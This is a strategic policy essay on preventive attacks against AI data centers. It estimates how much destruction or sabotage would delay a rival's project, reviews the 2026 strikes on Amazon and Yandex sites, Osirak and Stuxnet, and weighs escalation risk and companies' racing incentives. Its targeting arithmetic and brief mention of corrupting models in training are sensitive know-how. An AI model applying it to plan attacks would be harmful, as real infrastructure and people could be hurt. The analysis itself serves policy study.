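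New sites also open quickly. Since August 2024 the record for the largest one has doubled about every seven months. Suppose that on March 23, 2026, an attacker had wanted to push the largest site back to the size of the record six months earlier, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Only three sites in Epoch's data were bigger than that, so destroying three would have been enough. But a fourth site reached 560,000 two weeks later, and a fifth reached 450,000 ten days after that. The attacker would have had to destroy unfinished buildings as well. (Epoch's data cover only about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch looked for the largest sites first.)

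China has less computing power to fall back on than the United States. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January, and Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American chips to replace any they lose. The same amount of destruction would therefore probably delay a Chinese project for longer than an American one. This is a problem for MAIM as a restraint on the United States, because China has the stronger motive to attack but an American project could recover faster.

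### What breaks easily and what doesn't

Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centers are hard to replace because they take so much money and labor to build. But an attack can shut a data center down without destroying it. If it destroys the cooling and leaves the chips intact, the delay lasts until the cooling is repaired. The owner could also move the chips, but a data center on the scale of New Carlisle would need another building with a gigawatt of power, and few if any such buildings are empty.

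A lab can limit the damage by training a model at several sites at once, so that losing one site slows the project instead of stopping it. *Data Centers 2026*, from the trade newsletter Data Center Richness, describes multi-site training as a growing focus for the industry and points to Google's clusters of campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio.

The size of the delay then depends on how much work remains. Let *T* be the number of months left and *f* the share of the project's chips that an attack destroys. If progress is proportional to chips and the lab replaces none of them, the delay is

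*T* × *f*/(1 − *f*).

| Time left in the project | Delay if a quarter of the chips are lost | Share of chips an attack must destroy to cause a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 8 months | 20% |
| 12 months | 4 months | 33% |
| 6 months | 2 months | 50% |
| 1 month | 10 days | 86% |

A dispersed project is therefore hardest to delay when it is nearly finished, which is also when a rival would be most alarmed. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger has to destroy almost everything. Attacking early requires much less destruction, but the evidence is weaker and the lab has more time to replace what it lost. The formula also overstates the delay, because a lab would start replacing chips at once and would probably take them from its customers before it let an important training run slow down.

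Copied weights and the engineers' knowledge would normally survive an attack on buildings, so the rival would still know how to make the model and would only need somewhere to do it.

An attacker could also corrupt a model during training. Delaney points out that even a false claim to have done so might keep a government from trusting the model with military tasks until engineers had checked it. No one knows how long that check would take, but extra chips would not shorten the delay by much, because no chips would have been lost. Delaney also thinks that nuclear explosions high above the United States could set its AI back by years, but few governments would start a nuclear war to delay a rival.

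### The data centers attacked in 2026

Two wartime campaigns in 2026 provide evidence on how data centers recover from attacks. They hit infrastructure that banks, shops and government agencies used every day, and neither was a preventive attack on an AI project.

Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf on March 1. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Amazon divides its sites in each region into availability zones, which are supposed to fail independently, but the attack took down two of the three zones in the UAE at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

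Amazon at first expected the repairs to take at least a day. It soon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*). More than six months later the damaged sites were still offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Amazon then announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes damage to several zones in Bahrain, whereas the reports from March mention a single site there. By the time of Amazon's announcement, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data that was still accessible.

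The other campaign began in Ukraine. In late September Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers, including those of MiroHost and Parkovy. One strike disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Moscow claimed that the Ukrainian armed forces were using the centers. About two weeks later Ukraine responded by attacking Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs a search engine, a taxi service and online payments, among other services. President Volodymyr Zelensky explained the response by saying "We always respond in kind" (Antoniuk 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*).

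Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers between October 8 and October 11. The first strike started a fire at the center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and shut it down. The next disabled part of a center in the Kaluga region, and the last took one in Vladimir completely offline. Benson (2026) notes in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that Ukraine had not previously included data centers in its air campaign. Drones also hit a center belonging to Sber, Russia's largest bank, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

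After the first strike, Yandex moved work to its other sites, but its network connectivity still fell to about 70 percent of normal, as Antoniuk reported at the time. Email, taxis, food delivery and payments failed for many users. Yandex arranged for three competing cloud companies to take some of its customers.

Yandex's services recovered much faster than its buildings. By October 12, a day after the last strike, Yandex was restoring search, maps, taxis and mail, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on October 29 that the key functions of every service were working again. Experts consulted by Kommersant, another Russian newspaper, expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months, and those quoted by Euronews said months or years.

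The permanent losses were small and avoidable. Yandex lost 2.84 percent of its cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Vedomosti reported that by December Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files in its consumer storage service. A lab that keeps copies of its weights in several places should do at least as well.

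The three sites also housed a real, though modest, AI project. Yandex uses three supercomputers there, two of them in Sasovo, to train language models. Martin expected the strikes to set Russian AI back, because the machines run on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia would struggle to replace. Ten days later, according to Meduza, Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it was moving them to new sites. Yandex has a reason to reassure its customers, but if its claim is true, a strike can start a fire and close a data center without destroying the most important chips.

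A frontier lab could not easily copy this recovery. Yandex's three supercomputers had fewer than 4,000 A100s in total when the company presented them in 2021, and an A100 is much weaker than an H100. Trucks can carry that many chips to another building. New Carlisle has more than a hundred times as much equipment and needs about nine times as much power as all three Yandex sites combined (roughly 115 megawatts).

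Cloud services are also easier to move than a training run, because a bank's website can run on a few spare machines anywhere, while a frontier training run needs a great many closely connected chips at once. Yandex's recovery within three weeks is therefore a poor guide to how soon a large run would resume. The six months or more needed to replace equipment is a better guide for a lab with no spare capacity. A lab that can take over another company's cluster could resume within weeks.

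### Hardening after an attack

Attacks give data center owners a reason to protect their sites. Yandex has opened availability zones at secret locations and now applies backup rules by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Russia's digital and defense ministries are discussing how to protect the company's sites. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centers, although Hendrycks and colleagues expect that building them would be very expensive and cause years of delay.

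Moving to secret locations and making backups takes much less time than building tunnels. These measures would protect an ordinary cloud company better than a frontier lab, since nobody can keep a gigawatt campus secret for long. But even partial dispersal would make another attack less effective. A government that expects to need several attacks should therefore assume that the later ones will cause shorter delays.

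### Osirak and the program that followed

Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the best-studied preventive attack on a technology project. The bombs wrecked the French-supplied reactor and Iraq never rebuilt it, but the attack's effect on Iraq's progress toward a nuclear weapon is much less clear.

Political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer examined that effect in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using Iraqi sources. She found that Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to make a bomb but had no organized weapons program before the attack. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors could have noticed an attempt. After the attack, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret program to enrich uranium instead. It employed far more people, and inspectors did not discover its full extent until after the 1991 Gulf War.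 By then Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Khidhir Hamza, who worked in the program and later defected, said that it grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Some of Hamza's other claims proved unreliable, so these figures are at best a rough guide. The political scientist Dan Reiter also concluded in a 2005 article that the attack was not the success many people assumed.

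Defenders of the 1981 attack can point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Without the attack, Saddam might have expelled the inspectors and used the reactor for weapons. The delay, if there was one, lasted long enough for an unrelated war to end the program, but Israel could not have planned on that war. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied attacks on nuclear programs between 1942 and 2007 and found that successful attacks had delayed a few of the programs. Osirak therefore shows that an attack can backfire, but not that attacks usually do.

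A similar reaction could cancel the delay in an AI race. Suppose that a project has 24 months left and that an attack adds six. If its government then gives it enough money and chips to work 25 percent faster, it still finishes in 24 months. If it works 50 percent faster, it finishes in 20 months, four months sooner than without the attack. With only one month left, it would have to work seven times as fast to make up the six months. A backlash is therefore a greater risk for a government that attacks early, because a smaller speedup can cancel the delay.

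Both superpowers could increase their efforts after an attack. In the United States, private companies run the leading projects, and an attack could lead Washington to take them over and fund them as a matter of national survival. Beijing does not seem convinced that superintelligence is coming, and an American strike would be strong evidence that Washington believes it is. The comparison with Iraq is weaker on secrecy. Iraq hid thousands of people and several plants, but a secret AI program as large as today's leading ones would also have to hide its chips and its electricity use.

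### Stuxnet and the difficulty of measuring delay

Stuxnet damaged equipment at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, probably in 2009 and early 2010. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated in December 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated the delay to Iran's program at 18 months to two years, though some experts inside and outside the government doubted this.

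In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka examined international inspectors' records and found little sign that Stuxnet caused a lasting delay in Iran's uranium enrichment. Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the period when the worm was supposed to be holding it back. Barzashka thought any effect was brief, and that the worm's discovery might even have helped Iran by making it look for weaknesses in its systems.

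The estimates run from almost nothing to two years, even though inspectors were visiting the plant and counting centrifuges. AI labs have no such inspectors, so a government that sabotaged a training run might not learn whether it had delayed the project by a week or a year. It would then have to decide whether to follow up with a strike. It would relax too soon if it overestimated the delay, and it might bomb a project it had already stopped if it underestimated the delay.

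There is a stronger case for Stuxnet than for Osirak that the attack delayed a nuclear program long enough for a deal. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. But by then it had about 19,000 centrifuges, twice as many as when the worm struck, and most accounts credit sanctions and years of diplomacy more than sabotage. At most, the worm may have made other governments more willing to wait for the talks. Even that would be a useful result for an operation that killed nobody and did not start a war. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which sabotage needs only about a one in four chance of leading to a deal.

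### What would settle the question

Labs could measure part of the delay. During a training run, a lab could switch off one campus without warning its engineers and record how long the run took to return to its old speed. It could repeat the test with two campuses switched off, or without access to the saved copies of the model at one campus. The results would show whether training at several sites gives as much protection as the formula suggests. Governments would probably want to keep the results secret, since an attacker could use them to estimate how much it had to destroy.

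Outsiders could track how much of each lab's computing power is in its largest site. If that share falls as labs spread their training across more sites, an attack will delay them less, however large the sites become. Reports from the Gulf and Russia will also show how long it takes to replace damaged equipment, and whether Yandex's next language models are late.

It is harder to find out whether a delay would lead to a deal. War games could give some evidence if their designers told one group of players that an attack had set the leader back three months, and another group that it had set the leader back two years. If both groups rebuilt their data centers and kept racing, even a long delay would be a weak reason to attack.

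## Would an attack lead to a wider war?

A government could delay a rival's AI project by two years and still regret the attack if it started a war. In the earlier examples, the state with a 30 percent chance of winning the race had a net gain of 16 from a strike, after subtracting 50 for the harm the strike brought on it, and 17 from covert sabotage, after subtracting 5. Those gains assumed that the conflict stayed small. Suppose a wider war would do that state a further 1,000 in harm, five times the harm of losing the race. The strike is then worthwhile only if its chance of starting such a war is below 1.6 percent, and the sabotage only if that chance is below 1.7 percent.

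No intelligence agency can measure a risk that small. A government considering an attack would have to rely on arguments about how the victim would react and on a historical record that only partly fits AI.

### Why sabotage might stay limited

Covert sabotage of a training run can be done without killing anyone, and the attacker can deny it. Deniability can help prevent a wider war even when the victim knows who was responsible. During the Korean War, American commanders knew that Soviet pilots were flying against them, but Washington kept quiet. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that the American and Soviet governments both hid this fighting so that neither public would demand a bigger war.

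The record of cyber operations mostly supports this view. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet. American prosecutors later accused Iranian hackers of flooding US banks' websites with traffic, and most analysts blame Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Donald Trump called off air strikes and reportedly approved a cyberattack instead. In a survey experiment reported in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage.

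Doubt about who is responsible also slows governments down. In a set of cyberattack games, players reacted more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack (report reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2025). In the game about Russia, one security firm blamed the Russian government, another blamed independent activists, and the National Security Agency had not yet decided. The damage was bad enough that some players were ready to start retaliating without being certain.

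An attack on an AI project might leave less doubt about who was responsible. If an American training run failed shortly before it was due to produce a superintelligence, the US government would suspect China whatever the forensic evidence showed, because few others would have both the motive and the means. Also, none of these cyberattacks destroyed something that the victim thought its survival depended on.

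Katzke and Futerman point out that expecting an attack to stay limited can itself be dangerous, because it makes a government more likely to attack.

### Why it might look like the start of a war

Data centers that train AI often serve other customers too. According to Kahn, the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions. An Iranian news agency said that Iran had deliberately attacked the Bahrain site because of such military links. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes the attack's effects on civilian services, but nobody has established whether it also affected American military computing. NDTV reports that by the end of March, Iranian state media were threatening many American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

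If armed forces came to depend on commercial AI, sabotage meant only to stop a training run could also cut off their access to computers, and the victim might mistake it for preparation for a larger attack. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment analyzed a similar danger in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Some satellites and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack on them meant to win a conventional battle could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

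Sabotage could also be the actual start of a war. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which China moves against Taiwan while using cyberattacks to delay American forces. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as the systems that plan deliveries. The American team spread its defenses across both groups, while the attacker concentrated on West Coast ports. If a data center and several ports failed on the same day, an American president would have to consider an invasion of Taiwan as one explanation.

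Explaining its intentions may not help a state avoid a wider war. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation that Michael Swaine helped organize with American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance. Swaine's experience suggests that each state would also have to check how the other had understood its explanation.

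A missile strike removes most of the ambiguity that keeps sabotage from escalating. It would probably kill people and be in the news within the hour, and the victim's leaders could not pretend that nothing had happened. But a strike can be confined to one remote building, while malicious code may spread beyond its target. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain attributed to Russia's armed forces, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did some $10 billion of damage. Whether an attack is cyber or physical is therefore only a rough guide to the risk of war. The number of deaths, and whether the victim's armed forces can still operate, may matter as much.

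### American plans to attack China's nuclear program

The United States once came close to making this kind of decision about China. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to trace how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear program before it produced a bomb. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". According to another official, Kennedy wondered aloud about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities, apparently so that the United States could deny responsibility, as it could with sabotage.

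The administration sent spy planes and satellites to find the sites and asked the Soviet Union to help act against them. After Khrushchev refused, officials began making contingency plans for air attacks. In 1963 the CIA and the Pentagon became more interested in covert options, including a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

By late that year Robert Johnson, a State Department official, had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not pose a major threat to American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. He also concluded that attacking without Soviet support would do heavy political damage. Johnson accepted that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China in deterring attacks on its territory, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. But he judged that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove America's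 basic advantage. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk received Johnson's study well.

B.F. Jaeger and M. Weiner were more worried. In another study from 1963, they warned that a Chinese bomb could create political pressure on the United States to limit its response in a conflict, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Military Aspects of a Study*. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was still drawn to using force after reading Johnson's analysis. But 1964 was an election year, and the Soviet Union still would not help. Top officials came to think that an attack was viable only if China first committed a major act of aggression. China tested its bomb on October 16, 1964.

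The test also showed that American analysts had been wrong about the bomb's fuel. They had expected plutonium, but China used enriched uranium. An attack planned around plutonium could have missed the plant that enriched the uranium.

This case supports Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive attacks are rare even when leaders are frightened. But China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1963, and the Americans held back largely because careful analysis found that the danger was smaller than they had feared. In terms of the earlier examples, Johnson gave *b*, the chance that the new technology would make a rival dominant, a very low value. A government that gave *b* a high value for superintelligence would find little reassurance in this history.

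### Attacks on states that already had the bomb

The Soviet Union considered a similar attack on China in 1969, five years after China first tested a nuclear bomb. After fighting broke out on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders were alarmed enough to leave Beijing that October, when border talks began. The Soviet Union never attacked. China's small arsenal may have discouraged it, but so may American opposition and the prospect of a long land war with the world's most populous country.

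Territory held by nuclear-armed states has been attacked several times without leading to nuclear retaliation. Argentina invaded the British-held Falkland Islands in 1982, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991. India struck air bases inside Pakistan during four days of fighting in May 2025. The next month, Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in Russia.

Most past attacks on nuclear-armed states came during a war or in response to an earlier attack, and none was likely to destroy the target. No state is known to have bombed a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime to stop it from building something. Neither the United States nor China has deliberately bombed the other's homeland since China acquired nuclear weapons. The record is also biased toward safe outcomes, because governments presumably decided against the attacks that looked most likely to end in nuclear war.

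The pattern suggests that nuclear weapons limit the size and purpose of attacks more than they prevent attacks. A strike on one data center could fit that pattern if the victim believed the attacker wanted nothing more. An attack on dozens of data centers, chip plants and power stations would be hard to present as limited.

### If the deterrent itself seems to be at stake

A government may accept a much greater risk of war if it thinks a rival's AI will make its own nuclear weapons useless. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on China and the United States remaining vulnerable to each other. An American system that could find China's missiles would end that mutual vulnerability.

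In the numerical example, losing the race cost the state 200. If the state instead thinks that losing would be as bad as a wider war, the cost of losing rises to 1,000, and its expected payoff from racing on falls from −110 to −670. The table shows the highest chance of starting a war at which each kind of attack is still worthwhile:

| | Losing costs 200 | Losing costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage (20% chance of success) | 1.7% | 13% |
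| Strike (60% chance of success) | 1.6% | 35% |

A state that fears losing its deterrent is therefore more tempted to attack. It also has more reason to choose a strike over sabotage, because it now cares more about success than about limiting the consequences.

Even leaders who believe, despite Fearon's doubts, that AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal have alternatives to attack. They can build more missiles, hide them better or make them quicker to launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that states losing ground may be drawn to automating nuclear decisions, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. These measures increase the chance of a launch by mistake, but a government might well prefer them to bombing a nuclear power. Because they take time, a government would probably expand its arsenal if its deterrent eroded slowly, but attack would be one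 of the few options left if the deterrent eroded suddenly.

If the victim of an attack still expects to win the race after repairing the damage, it has a reason not to escalate, because a nuclear exchange would deprive it of that victory. Critics of preventive attack often leave this reason out. It no longer applies if the attack has done enough damage to put the rival ahead.

One experiment bears on how fear for the nuclear deterrent affects decisions, though it concerned hacking rather than superintelligence. It put 580 players, in 115 teams, through two crises between evenly matched nuclear states. The crises differed between teams only in the cyber weaknesses of the team's own nuclear command system and the weaknesses it could exploit in its enemy's. Teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, though vulnerable teams were more inclined to automate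 launch decisions or delegate them to subordinates. Teams that were confident they could disable the enemy's system posed the greater danger, because they attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

That result counts against the idea that frightened states always attack. It also gives some support to Burdette and Demelash's finding that the state with AGI may be more likely to attack. But the players feared a flaw in a computer system, which engineers can look for and repair, rather than a rival's permanent superiority.

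### Games about the AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the AI race. Four or more teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Tencent, and compete for chips, data and researchers as AI improves. By 2024 its facilitators had run 43 games over four years. They reported that states that had fallen behind often turned to direct conflict. They also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the world less stable, which is close to the worst result for an attacker.

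These findings come from facilitators' observations, and "often" is too vague to use as a rate in a calculation. The game is also designed to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which may prompt them to treat AI as decisive. A losing team has little reason to be patient because the game ends the same day.

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise examined an earlier stage of a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs. Participants had to recommend a course of action to the US president, and someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

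Participants' recommendations depended on their beliefs about AGI. Those who thought it would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and they gave more serious consideration to options that could make a crisis with China less stable. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity favored steps toward an understanding with China, even if that meant giving up some of the American lead. Predd and colleagues do not say that either group favored bombing. The exercise shows how Americans might begin to escalate, but it had no Chinese team to react, so it cannot show where the escalation would end.

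The aggressive response would also have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures to save time, which makes the 1960s a less reassuring precedent. In 1963 those procedures produced Johnson's study, which weakened the case for attack, and the government had almost a year to consider it. A president who expected a rival to have AGI within weeks might not wait for a similar study.

War games are better at showing how people reason than at predicting what governments will do. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, argues that much of a war game's value lies in how and why players reach their decisions, particularly when organizers run it only once or twice. The RAND exercise is useful in this way because it links belief in a first-mover advantage to more aggressive advice. But players don't risk losing their cities or being removed from office, so they may be bolder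 than real leaders. They may also be more cautious, because colleagues are watching. Americans who play Chinese leaders also bring American ideas about what those leaders fear.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could simulate the same AI crisis many times and change one fact at a time, as the experiment with 580 players did. Some teams would learn that malicious code had ruined a training run, and others that a missile had done the same damage. Researchers could also vary the number of deaths, how certain the teams were about who was responsible, and whether military computers had failed too. If teams retaliated about as harshly for the code as for the missile, the case for limited sabotage would be much weaker. Former Chinese officials should play the Chinese side, and in a separate set of runs, researchers should tell players that their nuclear deterrent would soon be useless.

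Real incidents will provide better evidence. If a government catches a rival sabotaging an AI lab and responds with sanctions or a matching cyberattack, that would support the view that such conflicts can stay small. Governments could also say more about which data centers their armed forces depend on. A rival would then know which sites it could not attack without appearing to start a war, but the same information would help a rival that wanted a war to choose targets.

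## How the threat of attack changes what AI companies gain from racing

Governments would decide whether to attack, but in the United States companies decide how fast to race. A war would mostly harm people who own no part of an AI company, so a chief executive might keep racing even when fear of war would restrain a president. The threat of attack slows a company only if it changes what the company itself gains by being ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* could not show this effect because its model does not include attacks.

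### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Two American companies are level in the race. Coming first is worth 100 to a company and coming second is worth 20. If one company spends an extra 5 on speed, its chance of coming first rises from 50 to 70 percent. Its expected payoff rises from 60 to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 71, a net gain of 11.

Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a rival state destroys the leader's project, which leaves the leader with nothing and puts the runner-up in first place. Finishing ahead is now worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, and finishing behind is worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44. The extra spending still raises the chance of finishing ahead by 20 percentage points, so it brings in 0.2 × (70 − 44) = 5.2 and costs 5, for a net gain of 0.2.

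| Situation | Value of finishing ahead | Value of finishing behind | Net gain from spending 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 20 | 11 |
| 30% chance of attack on the leader only | 70 | 44 | 0.2 |
| 30% chance of attack on both companies | 70 | 14 | 6.2 |
| Attack on both, and the government covers their losses | 100 | 20 | 11 |
| Attack on the leader only, and the government covers its loss | 100 | 44 | 6.2 |

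The company that spends loses more from an attack on both companies than from an attack on the leader alone, as its expected payoff falls from 71 to 48.2. But it still gains 6.2 by spending, because the attack shrinks both prizes. Spending leaves it worse off only if the chance of such an attack exceeds 69 percent, compared with 31 percent for an attack on the leader alone.

If the government covers both companies' losses, their original incentive to race returns in full, and taxpayers can expect to pay 0.3 × 120 = 36. If the attack hits only the leader, compensation restores only part of the incentive, because the runner-up still has a chance of taking the lead. To restore the rest, the government would also have to rebuild the leader's project quickly enough to keep it ahead.

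The company must also believe in the threat. If the real chance of an attack on the leader is 30 percent but the company estimates it at 5 percent, it expects to gain 9.2 from the extra spending, so it goes ahead. In this example, the threat restrains a company only if the company believes in it, bears the loss itself, and is a target because it leads. Otherwise the race continues and much of the loss falls on the public.

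The one exception is that a company might hold back if its own spending made an attack on everyone noticeably more likely. If its spending raised that chance from 20 to 30 percent, its net gain would again be only 0.2. But if five companies were racing and each added two of those ten percentage points, a company that raised the chance from 28 to 30 percent would have a net gain of 5.

A rival state also usually has little reason to attack only the leader, unless that company is far ahead of all the others in its country. If the state wants to slow American AI, destroying one company's project achieves little while another American company is a few months behind. Attacking several companies would work better, but the threat of that does less to discourage each company from racing than the threat of an attack on the leader alone.

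In 2026 Iran declared 18 American companies legitimate targets, and it did not single out the leaders in AI. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026) lists Dell, HP and Cisco among them, which mainly sell equipment. Hoffman's *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan was also on the list. No company could have got off the list by slowing its AI research. But the list is weak evidence about whom a preventive attacker would choose, because Iran was fighting a war and wanted to hurt the American economy.

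### Where companies build

A company can reduce its exposure to attack by building its data centers elsewhere. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a study funded by Google's charitable arm, treats the location of frontier data centers as a strategic choice and no longer just a commercial one. A company can train a model almost anywhere, but it has less freedom in placing the computers that answer customers' questions, because distance slows the answers. Training is therefore the easiest part of the business to move out of range, and it is also the part a preventive attacker would most want to stop.

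War can reduce the return on data centers in the Persian Gulf. Before the war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months on average in the United Arab Emirates, compared with two years in the United States. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates returns if the war adds six months to construction, 10 percent to costs other than computing equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the investment. Even these mild assumptions would push the return on an Emirati data center below that of an American one.

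Companies have nevertheless stayed. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that Amazon announced up to 50 megawatts of new capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and that Microsoft confirmed its Saudi data centers would open to customers in November 2026. The Emirati developer Khazna told them it had seen no drop in demand, though it probably would not announce one. An adviser to data center operators in the region said some foreign investors were carrying on almost as before while others were waiting. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* concludes that Iran tried to scare off global capital and failed.

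Customers may be harder to reassure than investors. Connor Martin points out in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that companies renting servers in the Gulf can reasonably ask for a guarantee that the disruption won't happen again, and no cloud company can give one.

The biggest change is to the UAE's planned five-gigawatt AI campus, which was to fill ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. It will now probably become a network of sites around the country, according to sources quoted in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Work on the first gigawatt continues, with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review for security and resilience.

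Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that developers already plan to put 67 percent of new U.S. data centers in rural areas. They are doing so because energy is cheaper there. But Defense.info describes an older concentration of computing, a few miles from the Pentagon, that is denser than anything in the Gulf.

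American nuclear forces also protect a company that builds in Texas, at no extra cost to the company. Brookings lists pressures to build abroad, including long waits for grid connections and several states' moves to halt new data centers. But a company that builds abroad comes under a foreign government's laws, and that government gains some leverage over it. An adversary may also not need force to cut a company off from its data centers there. The Modern War Institute suggests that in a regional conflict, China might press Malaysia to shut American companies out of their data centers in Johor.

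These decisions affect where companies race more than how hard they race. None of these sources describes a company training a smaller model or delaying one for fear of attack.

### Insurance and loans

Most commercial property policies exclude war. The law firm Bracewell (2026) describes standard wording that excludes "hostile or warlike action" by a government, although owners in Gulf states that are not parties to the war may be able to dispute the exclusion. Owners who want to be covered have to buy separate war insurance.

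War insurance has become very expensive in the Gulf. Hoffman reports figures from Aon, a large insurance broker, showing that a policy covering $100 million of war and terrorism damage cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million in early April 2026. The most coverage a developer could buy for one property fell from $3 billion to about $100 million. Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) adds that insurers were widening their exclusions and canceling policies at short notice.

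*Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test* (Delpuech, 2026), written for the rating agency S&P, estimates that a single large campus can contain $20 billion to $30 billion of insurable property. The largest war policy on offer in April would have covered at most 0.5% of that. If insurers had covered a $30 billion campus in full at the April price, the premium would have been $1.5 billion a year, ten times what Just Security's mild assumption implies.

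Even without a war, insurers cannot fully cover projects of this size. Delpuech expects owners to bear most of the risk of interrupted business and lost computing equipment themselves. Rosanes (2026), in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*, reports research by the broker Howden that found that risks from war, natural disasters and legal liability accumulate at data centers in ways that separate policies don't account for. After the March attacks, Amazon gave customers credits that cost it $150 million, none of it insured, according to Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*.

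So one condition for restraint holds reasonably well, since without government help a company whose data center is bombed would bear most of the loss. But the price of war insurance depends on a building's location, so a company pays the same premium whether it is first or fifth in AI. Hoffman's figures apply to hotels as well as data centers. None of these sources reports an insurer charging an American lab more because its lead might provoke China.

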